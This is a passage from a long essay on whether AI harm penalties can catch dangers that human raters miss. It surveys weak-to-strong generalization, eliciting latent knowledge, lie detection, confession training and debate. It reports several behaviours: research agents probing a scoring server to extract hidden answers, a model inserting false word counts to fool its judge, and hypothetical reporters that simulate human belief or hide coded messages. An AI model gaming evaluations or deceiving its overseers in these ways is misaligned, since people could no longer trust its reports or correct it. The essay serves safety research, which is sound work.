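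Yet on the language tasks, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did. The critic in the forum discussion saw this as evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, since better learners should pick up regular mistakes more easily. The defender replied with a rough calculation from the paper's graphs. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student agrees with 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, the student is wrong in 34% of all cases, including 28% where it repeats the teacher's mistake.

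Another participant objected that not all of these mistakes were copied. Some questions are hard for both models, so they would share some mistakes even if both had learned from correct answers. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on copying, and the graph it used cannot show how far below that limit the true figure is.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues tested more directly whether the kind of mistake matters. They trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. The teacher classifiers could use only some of its features. The students learned from the teachers' answers and could use all the features, so they could reproduce those answers exactly. These students were hardly more accurate than their teachers. When the researchers instead trained students on correct labels with enough flipped at random to match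 the teachers' accuracy, the students were much more accurate than their labels.

They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random noise to the labels of one of these easily copied teachers. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so its accuracy ended up close to that of the original teacher.

In another experiment, every question included a sentence that stated whether the teacher thought the answer was correct and then asked for the student's view. The student could now copy the teacher by reading that sentence. On average, it recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Even with the term that encouraged confidence, it recovered only 4.6%, compared with about 80%.

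These results support Yudkowsky's argument when the student can easily predict its teacher's mistakes. He assumes this condition, but the main experiments did not meet it. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will think and say, because those models learn from human writing. The students in their experiments had no special training in imitating small language models, so the researchers warn that their main results may be too optimistic.

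A student may also have recovered the right answers easily because it had already seen similar questions in pretraining. To check this, the researchers used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to teach newer models that had learned from unlabelled images. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. The stronger of two students reached 64.2%, which closed about 41% of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling of 74.9%. A student can therefore use knowledge that nobody had put into words for it, but it must already have that knowledge. A model might know enough chemistry to recognise the problem with the solvent, but if it had never worked out how the compound behaves in soil, trusting its own judgement would not help.

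### Better methods since 2023

The best result so far comes from AI agents that did the research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days adjusting four existing methods on a task about preferences between chatbot answers. Their best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. The teacher model had 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student had 4 billion.

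Several of the agents' methods looked for signs that the teacher was wrong. One estimated how the teacher's error rate varied with features of each example, such as the teacher's confidence and whether the student's answer agreed. It then corrected the labels and recovered 78% of the gap. This method can address systematic errors because it doesn't assume the teacher is equally reliable on every example. But it needs the student's initial answers to contain useful information about the truth.

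The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but the label-correcting method did not work on Anthropic's own systems. With the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 as the student, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they did not ask for those preferences in the best way, since they tried only a forced choice between two answers.

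*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) is a theoretical study of one kind of systematic error. A teacher that learns to tell cows from camels may come to rely on the background if most of the cows it sees are in pastures and most of the camels are in deserts. Let η₁ be the share of unusual cases, such as a cow in a desert, in the teacher's training data, and η₂ their share in the data it labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, the student always outperforms the teacher once it has enough labels. If they differ, the student may not outperform the teacher even with unlimited labels, and its gain over the teacher tends to shrink as (η₂ − η₁)² grows.

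For a penalty model, the two shares may well differ, because an AI searching for high rewards can propose unusual plans more often than people do. Liu and colleagues found that retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved its performance in such cases. Their theory still favours the student, because it assumes that the teacher learns from correct labels and could in principle represent the right answer. The teacher's mistakes therefore come from limited data, but reviewers who have never heard of the breakdown product have no correct labels to learn from.

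A student model's confidence is not always a reliable guide either. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examined four ways of training a strong model from a weak one, using data about safety and helpfulness, and warns that the strong model can be confidently wrong in the weak model's blind spots. It found that variance in the strong model's confidence scores could serve as an early warning. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to learn when a student should trust its teacher. It cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong labels can completely disrupt learning when new examples differ from familiar ones.

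### Telling a discovery from a mistake

A penalty model that predicts ratings less exactly may therefore track actual harm better, but it may also just be a worse model. In the example with 10,000 plans, the most accurate predictor with a threshold of 0.5 flags all 700 visible harms and nothing else. Consider two other models that each flag 150 additional plans:

| Model | Agreement with raters' majority | Harms caught, of 1,000 | False alarms |
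|---|---|---|---|
| Exact predictor | 100% | 700 | 0 |
| Also flags 150 invisible harms | 98.5% | 850 | 0 |
| Also flags 150 harmless plans | 98.5% | 700 | 150 |

The last two models match the ratings equally well, but less closely than the exact predictor does. Developers who choose the model that best matches the ratings will reject the one that catches the most harm.

The same problem affected Burns and colleagues' experiments. On the language tasks, they could stop training either when the student agreed most with its teacher or when the student was most accurate. The second option recovered 10 percentage points more of the gap, but it required the correct answers, so they describe it as cheating.

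Theory can sometimes show that disagreement is an improvement. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount on which they disagree:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

If the student copies its teacher exactly, the disagreement is zero and the formula doesn't guarantee any gain. Even when they disagree, the developers need to know that the assumptions hold, which they can't check from the ratings alone. According to the same study, the teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, and raters are neither when they can't recognise the harm.

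### Tests with known answers

Researchers can test whether a model's disagreements with its raters are useful by choosing questions that the researchers can answer but the raters cannot. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-grade pupils, aged eight or nine, supervise strong models. To test a penalty model this way, organisers could remove the laboratory reports from a set of proposals and ask reviewers to rate what remains. The model would learn from those ratings, and toxicologists who had read the reports would judge which warnings were right.

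*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task that people do poorly, although the answer is known. Annotators read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and chose which was more likely to be the man's. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, so consistency among ratings is not enough to show that they are right. The paper also describes a method that uses no human labels and looks for answers that fit together according to the model. This method did no better than guessing when the "better" poem was defined as whichever mentioned the sun, because nothing connected that preference with the model's existing concept of a good poem.

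*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder tests for methods of this kind and for methods that train a model on easy questions in the hope that it will also answer hard ones correctly. In one test, a model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers had added a remark to one of the two solutions, chosen at random, saying that a character agreed with it. In another test, the model had to classify political statements as true or false. Many methods detected the character's agreement or the statement's political leaning instead of the truth.

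Two of the researchers' other tests resemble the conditions a penalty model would face. Harmful plans may be rare, so they tried training sets in which 99% or all of the computer commands were safe. Some questions may have no answer the model can know, so they mixed mathematics with political opinions to test whether the model would be less confident about the opinions. No method did reliably well on any of the challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The tests used Llama 3.1 models that answered without reasoning first, so stronger models might do better.

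The answers must also stay secret while developers choose a method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues kept the answers on a separate server that returned only a score, but they let the agents submit as often as they liked. Some agents worked out individual answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On the programming task, they ran the programs to see which worked, bypassing both teacher and student. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and they recommend testing any method on entirely new data.

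Success on such tests would be good evidence about harms that specialists know and ordinary raters do not, provided the raters' mistakes were as predictable as in real use. It would be weaker evidence about harms that nobody can label. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) similarly warns about its own results, which come from problems with measurable outcomes and, as Bowkis and colleagues caution, may not carry over to work that is hard to supervise.

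Past discoveries could provide a more demanding test. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1974, add ratings from people who considered CFCs safe, and see whether the model still penalised CFCs. If it did, it would have identified a harm that its raters and the writers of its training text had missed. But this test works only for harms that people have since discovered, which may be easier to find than those still unknown.

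## Can the AI be made to report the harms it knows about?

An AI that plans well has to predict what its plans will do, so it may foresee a harm that reviewers would miss. In the factory example, a planner that knows enough chemistry to find the new solvent might also predict that the breakdown product will reach the groundwater. The penalty does not use that prediction, because the penalty model learned only how people rate plans without being told about the contamination. One reply to the objection is therefore to base the penalty on how people would rate a plan after hearing what the AI expects to happen.

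Having the AI report the harms it knows about could close the part of the judgement gap that comes from missing facts, without anyone having to discover those facts independently. But the AI would have to report its own predictions rather than what people already believe. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting it to do so "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. They don't define knowledge formally, but they consider it a clear failure if a model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event will happen.

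### The SmartVault

The AI guarding a diamond in their main example runs an imaginary building called the SmartVault. It operates many locks, traps and other devices, often in combinations too complicated for people to follow, and chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A model called the predictor receives the start of a camera's video and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs the video it expects to follow.
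2. Another model, which has learned from people's ratings of such videos, predicts how good the outcome would look to them.
3. The AI compares many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted rating.

This works as long as the camera shows what is happening in the room. But the search may find a sequence of actions that lets a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The predicted video then looks perfect, and people can't tell from the actions that anything is wrong. This can happen without any part of the system intending to deceive, because the search selects for videos that look good.

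Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the theft. After the tampering, the video depends on the picture instead of the room, so a predictor that ignored the picture would predict the video incorrectly.

They therefore add a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions like "Is the diamond still in the room?" A "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the theft worked.

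People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter's training might use cases in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. This training is meant to produce a reporter that also answers truthfully in harder cases, but two very different reporters would do equally well in training.

The direct translator puts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that contain the diamond and reports whether they are in the vault or in a robber's bag. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

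| Is the diamond still in the room? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays, and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a convincing picture | No | Yes | None |

Training gives no reason to prefer a model that reports what the AI knows over one that simulates human judgement, since the two differ only where people can't provide a reliable label. But a human simulator would be useless for finding harms that people can't recognise. It predicts human judgement, as the original penalty model does, so a plan that fools people will pass both.

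### Why mistaken labels favour the human simulator

The two reporters score equally well only if every label is correct. Suppose people answer 10,000 training questions and get 20 wrong because a robber has fooled them. The direct translator disagrees with those 20 labels. The human simulator predicts that people will be fooled, so it matches all 10,000 labels and scores better.

Even one label that reflects the questioner's mistaken belief can favour a human simulator, which says what the questioner thinks is true, over an AI that tells the truth. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains that the simulator's rule then fits every label, while "tell the truth" fits all but one. Unpredictable slips, such as pressing the wrong key, give the human simulator much less of an advantage.

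Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the problem. Training could count an answer as wrong only when people are confident that another answer is clearly better. A second AI could point out how people might be mistaken before they decide. Needing fewer labels would also help. If 10,000 were enough, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would probably leave no errors among them.

They consider these approaches promising and treat labelling mistakes as the lesser difficulty, because both reporters would fit even perfect labels equally well. Giving mistakes less weight may be reasonable for a diamond, whose location is a plain fact, but it is harder to accept for harm. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted many wrong programs after testing them, and a training set built from such judgements would contain many predictable mistakes.

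### Attempts to favour the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues tested their ideas on paper. One person proposes a training method, and another looks for a conceivable situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. One such case is enough to reject the method, even if it is unlikely. A counterexample therefore shows that a method is not guaranteed to work, but not that it would usually fail.

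**Labels from someone who knows more.** A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that predicts the watchers' beliefs would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could instead reason like an extremely thorough person who checks the camera's software for every weakness a human could think of. It would notice all the operator's tricks and answer every training question correctly, but still miss an attack based on physical principles that no human knows.

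Penalising complexity in the reporter might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, whereas the translator needs something more like a dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor while the model of people stays the same size, so beyond some point simulating a person is simpler. If the predictor describes the world in terms of atoms or fields, for example, even working out how many people are in a room may take a long and complicated translation.

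Penalising the reporter for computing time might favour the direct translator over the human simulator, because the translator can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached, while the simulator has to work out from the video what a human would believe. This fails if the training questions require only fairly easy reasoning, because the time needed for simulation then stays fixed while lookups get slower as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the one about simplicity, since well-chosen training questions might make simulation too slow.

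A related method favours reporters that can answer before the predictor has finished computing the video. The counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and who will steal it only if the theft is undetectable. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though nobody can yet say whether it will disappear. A reporter trained to answer early could learn to reply "safe" as soon as the available information shows either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

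Training could penalise a reporter for giving inconsistent answers. For example, if two thefts are nearly identical but only one leaves a visible clue, a human simulator reports that one and denies the other, and a person who compares the answers may become suspicious. But a bad reporter could learn which checks people apply and give false answers that pass them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, though they call their argument far from watertight. However, keeping a large set of lies consistent might take more computation than telling the truth.

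### The random reporter and the disguised simulator

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the organisation behind *Eliciting latent knowledge*, offered prizes for better methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had already listed. ARC then described new counterexamples to the main kinds of proposal, so winning a prize did not mean that a proposal had solved the problem.

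Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening, which training could do by rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. If two situations produce the same video but only one involves a theft, a human simulator gives the same answer in both, while a direct translator gives different answers.

A reporter can satisfy this test by guessing at random. Suppose that a person who saw the video would think there was a 95% chance that the diamond was safe. The reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers, and answer "safe" for 95% of states and "stolen" for the rest. Its answers would vary as required, but would not depend on whether the diamond had been stolen.

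Other entrants proposed to detect the human simulator by checking whether the reporter contains a model of people. If a second AI could easily use the reporter's internal workings to predict other human behaviour, the reporter would probably be a simulator, and training could penalise it.

The counterexample is a human simulator whose code has been scrambled. Programmers can scramble a program so that it still works but people can learn very little from its code about how. A scrambled simulator would give the same answers as before without helping anyone predict people. Scrambling adds complexity, but the scrambled simulator may still be simpler than a direct translator if direct translation is much more complicated than simulation. ARC does not show that ordinary training would produce a scrambled simulator, but the example shows that failing to find a model of people inside a reporter is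 weak evidence of honesty if training has rewarded the reporter for hiding one.

Proposals that reward a reporter for being useful to another AI face a similar problem. The reporter could convey information through its choice of words, in a code the other AI understands, while its answers were literally false.

### A penalty that uses the AI's knowledge

Let D(x) be a direct translator's answers to a set of questions about plan x. The AI would then choose the plan that maximises

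R(x) − λ·E[J | x, D(x)]

The last term is the average rating that people would give the plan after reading these answers. Developers would still need a penalty model to predict that rating, so a prediction gap would remain. But raters would no longer be limited to what they could see in the plan.

If the reporter were a human simulator with answers S(x), people would hear only what they already believed. Usually this would leave the penalty unchanged:

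E[J | x, S(x)] = E[J | x]

It could even lower the penalty, if people took the answers as independent confirmation that the plan was safe.

In the factory example, suppose learning about the groundwater raises the solvent's penalty from 0.1 to 0.9, while the contractor's stays at 0.1. With rewards of 9 for the solvent and 7 for the contractor, the contractor now has the higher score for any λ above 2.5.

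The gain across many plans depends on what the AI foresees and how people respond. Of the 10,000 plans considered earlier, 300 had invisible harms. Suppose the AI foresees 200 of these, and people would condemn 180 of the 200 after hearing about them:

| Plans with invisible harms | Number | Within reach of the new penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI foresees the harm, and people would condemn it | 180 | Yes |
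| AI foresees the harm, but people would accept it | 20 | No |
| AI does not foresee the harm | 100 | No |

The penalty could now catch 880 of the 1,000 harmful plans, including the 700 with visible harms. If people continued to approve all the harmless plans, the share of harmful plans among those that pass would fall from 3.2% to 1.3%. Lowering the threshold could not achieve this. With a human simulator, the penalty would catch none of the 300 plans whose harms people cannot see. The figures of 200 and 180 are illustrative, and nobody knows the real proportions.

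### Harms that an honest answer would leave out

The SmartVault example may overstate how likely the AI is to know about the harm. The vault's predictor has to account for tampering because tampering changes the video it learned to predict. If nobody tests the groundwater, contamination may have no effect on the planner's training data, so the planner could choose the solvent for its price and cleaning power without modelling what happens in the soil. It would foresee the harm only if it had learned enough chemistry elsewhere and applied it to this plan. Similarly, an AI in 1930 could have found CFCs by searching for stable, non-flammable gases without considering the stratosphere.

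People also have to ask a suitable question. In 1930 nobody would have asked whether a refrigerant released chlorine near the ozone layer, but someone might have asked whether it would lead to more cancer. An AI that had foreseen the whole chain of events could have answered that question without explaining the chain. Questions about outcomes people care about are therefore likely to reveal more harms than questions about mechanisms they already suspect.

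Even these questions would miss some influences. Christiano and colleagues imagine tiny machines in a person's brain that lead him to say "7" when someone asks for a random number. Their version of ELK would allow the reporter to call this randomness, because the person asking has no better concept for it. They propose handling subtle manipulation separately.

An honest answer may also be misleading if it leaves out uncertainty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes to be true. It defines an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable. An AI that thought the solvent had a 40% chance of contaminating the groundwater would therefore be honest if it answered that the solvent would not contaminate it, but this answer omits the probability needed to set a penalty.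 The same paper warns that rewarding true answers in training may still produce an AI that is dishonest in other situations.

Even a complete and honest report would leave the penalty unchanged for harms that people would knowingly accept.

### Reading knowledge from a model's internal activity

Researchers have begun to test parts of this idea on real models. Most experiments concern facts that people can check, because researchers need to know the right answer to score a method.

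One approach is to read the answer from the model's internal activity. Mallen and Belrose (2024) worked with "quirky" language models, which give systematically wrong answers in some contexts. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple classifiers could recover the correct answers from the models' internal activity even when their outputs were wrong. This is encouraging, but people already knew the correct answers, so the result does not show that the method works on facts beyond human knowledge.

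*MechELK* (2026) uses a more elaborate method, which locates internal features that seem to carry knowledge, intervenes on them to check that the link is not an accidental correlation, and then uses them to bring out the answer. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's output was wrong or evasive. Counting these cases also requires an answer to compare against.

As with the two reporters, a classifier trained on known facts may learn to recognise what people believe instead of what is true, because the two coincide in its training data. The probe's failure on Wen and colleagues' misleading programs is another reason for caution, though the model that wrote them may not have known they were wrong.

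### Models that lie or keep secrets

Other experiments use models that conceal something the researchers know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One answered in ways that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. A second AI, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret. The most effective techniques involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue, which led it to reveal what it would otherwise have denied.

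The test resembles a real investigation in that the auditor did not know the secret in advance. But the researchers knew it, because they had put it there, and a user's gender is the kind of fact that anyone could understand and check.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on various models that say things they believe to be false. The best methods trained models on general examples of avoiding deception and used prompts that encouraged honesty. Training models to admit deception raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five kinds of test that the training had not covered. Despite this large improvement, nearly half the answers were still dishonest, even though the researchers were asking questions whose answers they knew.

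Detecting lies has proved difficult too. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained detectors on lies that open-source models had told. On unfamiliar kinds of lie, the detectors were barely better than models only instructed to look for lies, and larger instructed models often beat them. Developers using a detector on harms nobody can label would be relying on it to generalise to unfamiliar lies.

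Some earlier results may not concern lies, because a model that learns to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that existing test models often fail this requirement, which makes both good and bad results for lie detectors hard to interpret. They built 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning to verify that the models believed the opposite of what they said. This gives researchers a better test of honesty, but it still covers only beliefs that people can identify.

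### Training models to confess

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to reward a model for honesty even when it has cheated. The model first completes a task and then writes a "confession", in which it lists what a good answer should have achieved and reports whether its own answer did so. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the task. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward it gained by cheating and earn a second one for admitting it.

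Barak and colleagues expect honest confessions to earn more reward than false ones, because an admission is often easier to support than a lie. This can hold even if the judge is sometimes fooled. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, a true one earns more on average as long as the judge confirms it more than half the time.

They tested this with a deliberately weak AI judge. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long. As training continued, the judge became worse at noticing when an answer broke the rule. But the confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate and eventually disclosed nearly all the failures.

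This experiment is closer to the SmartVault than the others are. The false word counts correspond to the picture in front of the camera, and the model learned to report them to the judge they had fooled. The facts were hard for the judge to check, but people could check them by counting the words.

The result suggests that confessions could help with harms that are hard to discover but easy to confirm. If an AI admitted that a solvent leaves a dangerous residue, a laboratory could check by testing the compound in soil. Confessions seem less likely to help with harms that nobody could confirm even after hearing about them, because the judge would have no basis for rewarding a true confession over a false one.

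Confession training had more modest effects on a set of other tests. It mainly led models to state clearly more often that they had failed, where they had previously said they were unsure. This could mean that they had become more thorough, not more honest. On one test, where models were told that a high score would prevent their release, confessions seemed to get worse. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases, in which a model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid a high score.

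Models were also less likely to confess properly when they had failed through confusion than when they had cheated on purpose. This matters because invisible harms may involve no cheating. A planner that recommends the solvent may have followed every instruction and have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer honestly without raising problems that nobody knew to ask about, and that confessions come after the event. To prevent harm, developers would need to obtain them at the planning stage.

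### Consistency without labels, and imaginary judges

If human labels lead a model towards human mistakes, one option is to train it without those labels. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has a model label a set of questions itself and resolves any contradictions. A version for large datasets then divides the questions into groups, trains the model on all but one group, and has it relabel the group left out. After many rounds, the model should be able to predict each label from the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this and similar methods have matched training on true labels. It attributes their success to a preference for answers that are simple by the standards of the pretrained model.

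These comparisons again require tasks with known answers. The theory also gives a reason for caution about unknown harms, because a pretrained model learns mostly from what people have written. A well-informed person in 1930 held mutually consistent beliefs, including that CFCs were safe. A search for consistent answers could settle on those beliefs unless the model had also learned facts that conflicted with them.

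Developers could also keep the flawed ratings but tell the model how flawed they are. Some entrants in ARC's competition proposed training the model on judgements from a series of increasingly careful judges, then asking it to predict what an even better judge would say. ARC objected that the model might learn to imitate a somewhat better judge who could still miss some tampering. Labelling each judgement with the quality of its judge might prevent this, but nobody could be sure how the model would interpret a label it had never seen.

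*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of the idea in two small experiments. In one, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for agreeing with a wrong answer depended on how "suggestible" the judge was, which each prompt stated as a percentage. During training, suggestibility ranged from 50% to 150%. The researchers then tested the model with a judge described as 0% suggestible.

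The model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Its overall accuracy was 73.8%, against 51.5%. These figures are averages over nine training runs. In three of those runs, the method failed to overcome the model's original tendency to agree.

In the other experiment, a model learned from politically slanted texts that carried labels such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". When the researchers asked for an "unbiased" text, 64.8% of its responses were even-handed, compared with 49.8% without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the drop.

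People can easily check one-digit sums, and an AI from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts judged the political balance. The experiments show that a model can respond sensibly to a description of a judge it has not encountered before. But extrapolating from a 50% judge to a 0% one is fairly easy, and the model surely knew how to add. Extrapolating to a judge who knows everything relevant about a new chemical is much harder, and the model may know too little chemistry to do it.

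### ARC's research in 2026

In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that ELK could be solved even in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. ARC has since moved to the more basic problem of explaining why neural networks behave as they do. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Christiano announced his return as executive director and set out ARC's current plan.

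The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate how a network will behave from its internal structure instead of running it on many examples. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, reports early success with a simple kind of network. ARC has an algorithm that estimates such a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does, when the two methods are compared on average over random settings of the weights. Trained networks have a great deal of structure that random ones lack, and ARC does not yet have a full method for finding and using it.

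If the approach worked for large models, developers could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, even if it had never done so in a test, and train it to reduce that estimate. Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He considers it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is practical. If the approach fails, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

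Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the programme closest to the SmartVault. The camera normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. A detector that could identify this cause could raise an alarm when the same image had a different one, so nobody would need to rely on a reporter's answers. According to the personal account, nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

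Such a detector would work better for tampering than for ordinary ignorance, because tampering gives the good rating an unusual cause, as when a thief rigs the camera. Reviewers who approve the solvent do so for the same reason they approve most harmless plans, which is that they know of no hazard.

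## Can assistance let human judges recognise more harms?

Reviewers may still recognise a hazard they were unaware of when someone points it out. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they could not judge unaided. A penalty that predicts human judgement can be no better than that judgement, so these methods try to improve the judgement.

A penalty model could learn how people rate plans after receiving such help. This penalty would resemble one based on the AI's own honest report, except that the help can come from an AI trained to win arguments.

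Suppose that in the example with 10,000 plans, an AI critic finds the hidden flaw in 60% of the 300 plans with invisible harms and convinces the judges in 70% of those cases. The penalty could then catch 126 more harmful plans, or 826 of the 1,000. If the critic also led the judges to reject 3% of the 9,000 harmless plans, 8,904 plans would pass, and 2.0% of them would be harmful, compared with 3.2% without the critic. A critic that persuaded the judges but found no real flaws would only add false alarms.

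### Critique, recursive reward modelling and debate

In the simplest kind of help, one AI proposes a plan, a second AI, the critic, lists its flaws, and a person rates the plan after reading the list. Developers train the critic by rewarding objections that people judge to be correct and important. True objections should earn rewards because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. For example, few reviewers would think to ask what a solvent turns into in soil, but many could follow a laboratory report that the critic had found.

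In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers first train AI helpers on narrow tasks that people can judge. People then use those helpers to rate a more capable AI, which can in turn help them rate the next one. For the factory, one helper might search the chemical literature, another estimate how fast each compound breaks down, and a third summarise the likely effects on drinking water. A true objection should surface because each contribution is small enough for somebody to check. The method assumes that evaluating a task is easier than doing it. Errors must also stay small, since a mistake that people reward in an early helper can distort every later evaluation that relies on that helper.

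In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in the same year, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each earns reward for winning, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In the solvent case, one AI might claim that the plan is safe because bacteria in the soil destroy the compound. Its opponent could reply that the bacteria only turn it into something more persistent, and cite a test. The first AI might dispute how long the test ran. The judge would then need to decide only whether the test lasted two days or two years, which takes no knowledge of chemistry. A false claim should lose because its defender eventually has to say something the judge can see is wrong.

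### The formal claim for debate

A debate can be much shorter than the argument behind it. Suppose every claim rests on ten smaller claims, and this continues for six levels. The full argument then contains a million basic claims, too many for a person to check. In a debate, the opponent picks the weakest of the ten claims at each level, and the judge checks only the one basic claim at the end.

Irving and his co-authors expressed this in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. They modelled the judge as a computer whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can settle any problem in the class NP by checking a single written argument. A debate between perfect players lets the judge settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way but no limit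 on time. Many researchers believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict, and concludes that even complex tasks may require very little human judgement.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so they find every flaw. It also assumes that the judge answers the final small question correctly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what else developers would need before they could rely on debate to train a safe AI. For example, training would have to explore enough strategies to find the winning ones, and good debaters would have to be able to defeat deliberately confusing arguments.

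The assumption of unlimited power also matters for invisible harms, because real debaters may miss them too. A perfect opponent would work out what happens to the solvent in groundwater, but if neither real debater knows about the contamination, the judge will probably approve the plan.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Limited debaters also have trouble finding flaws they know exist. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described debates between people in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these "obfuscated arguments" and had no remedy for them.

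*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. A computer can quickly test whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows a fast method for finding the factors of one that isn't. Suppose Alice, a dishonest debater, claims that the product of two huge primes is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, can run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of these claims is false. But he cannot tell which range to challenge, and Alice wins if he picks the wrong one.

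In a safety review, Alice might divide a plan's effects into hundreds of technical claims. Bob could have good statistical reasons to think that plans of this kind cause damage without being able to identify the flaw in this one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the false claim, and gives probabilities instead:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states how likely he thinks each answer is.
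2. Alice splits the question into a small number of subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice says whether Bob's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right. She gains if his new probabilities show that she was right about the direction of his error, and loses if she was wrong.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats on it.
5. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the same scoring compares Bob's probability with that verdict.

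If Alice splits the prime-number claim into 100 ranges, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each has a 1% chance of being the one. This fits his belief that the number is not prime. Alice would have to name a range where he is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. Whichever range she picks, Bob will most likely be out by one percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. (The example uses 100 for convenience. The protocol itself needs far fewer subclaims per step.)

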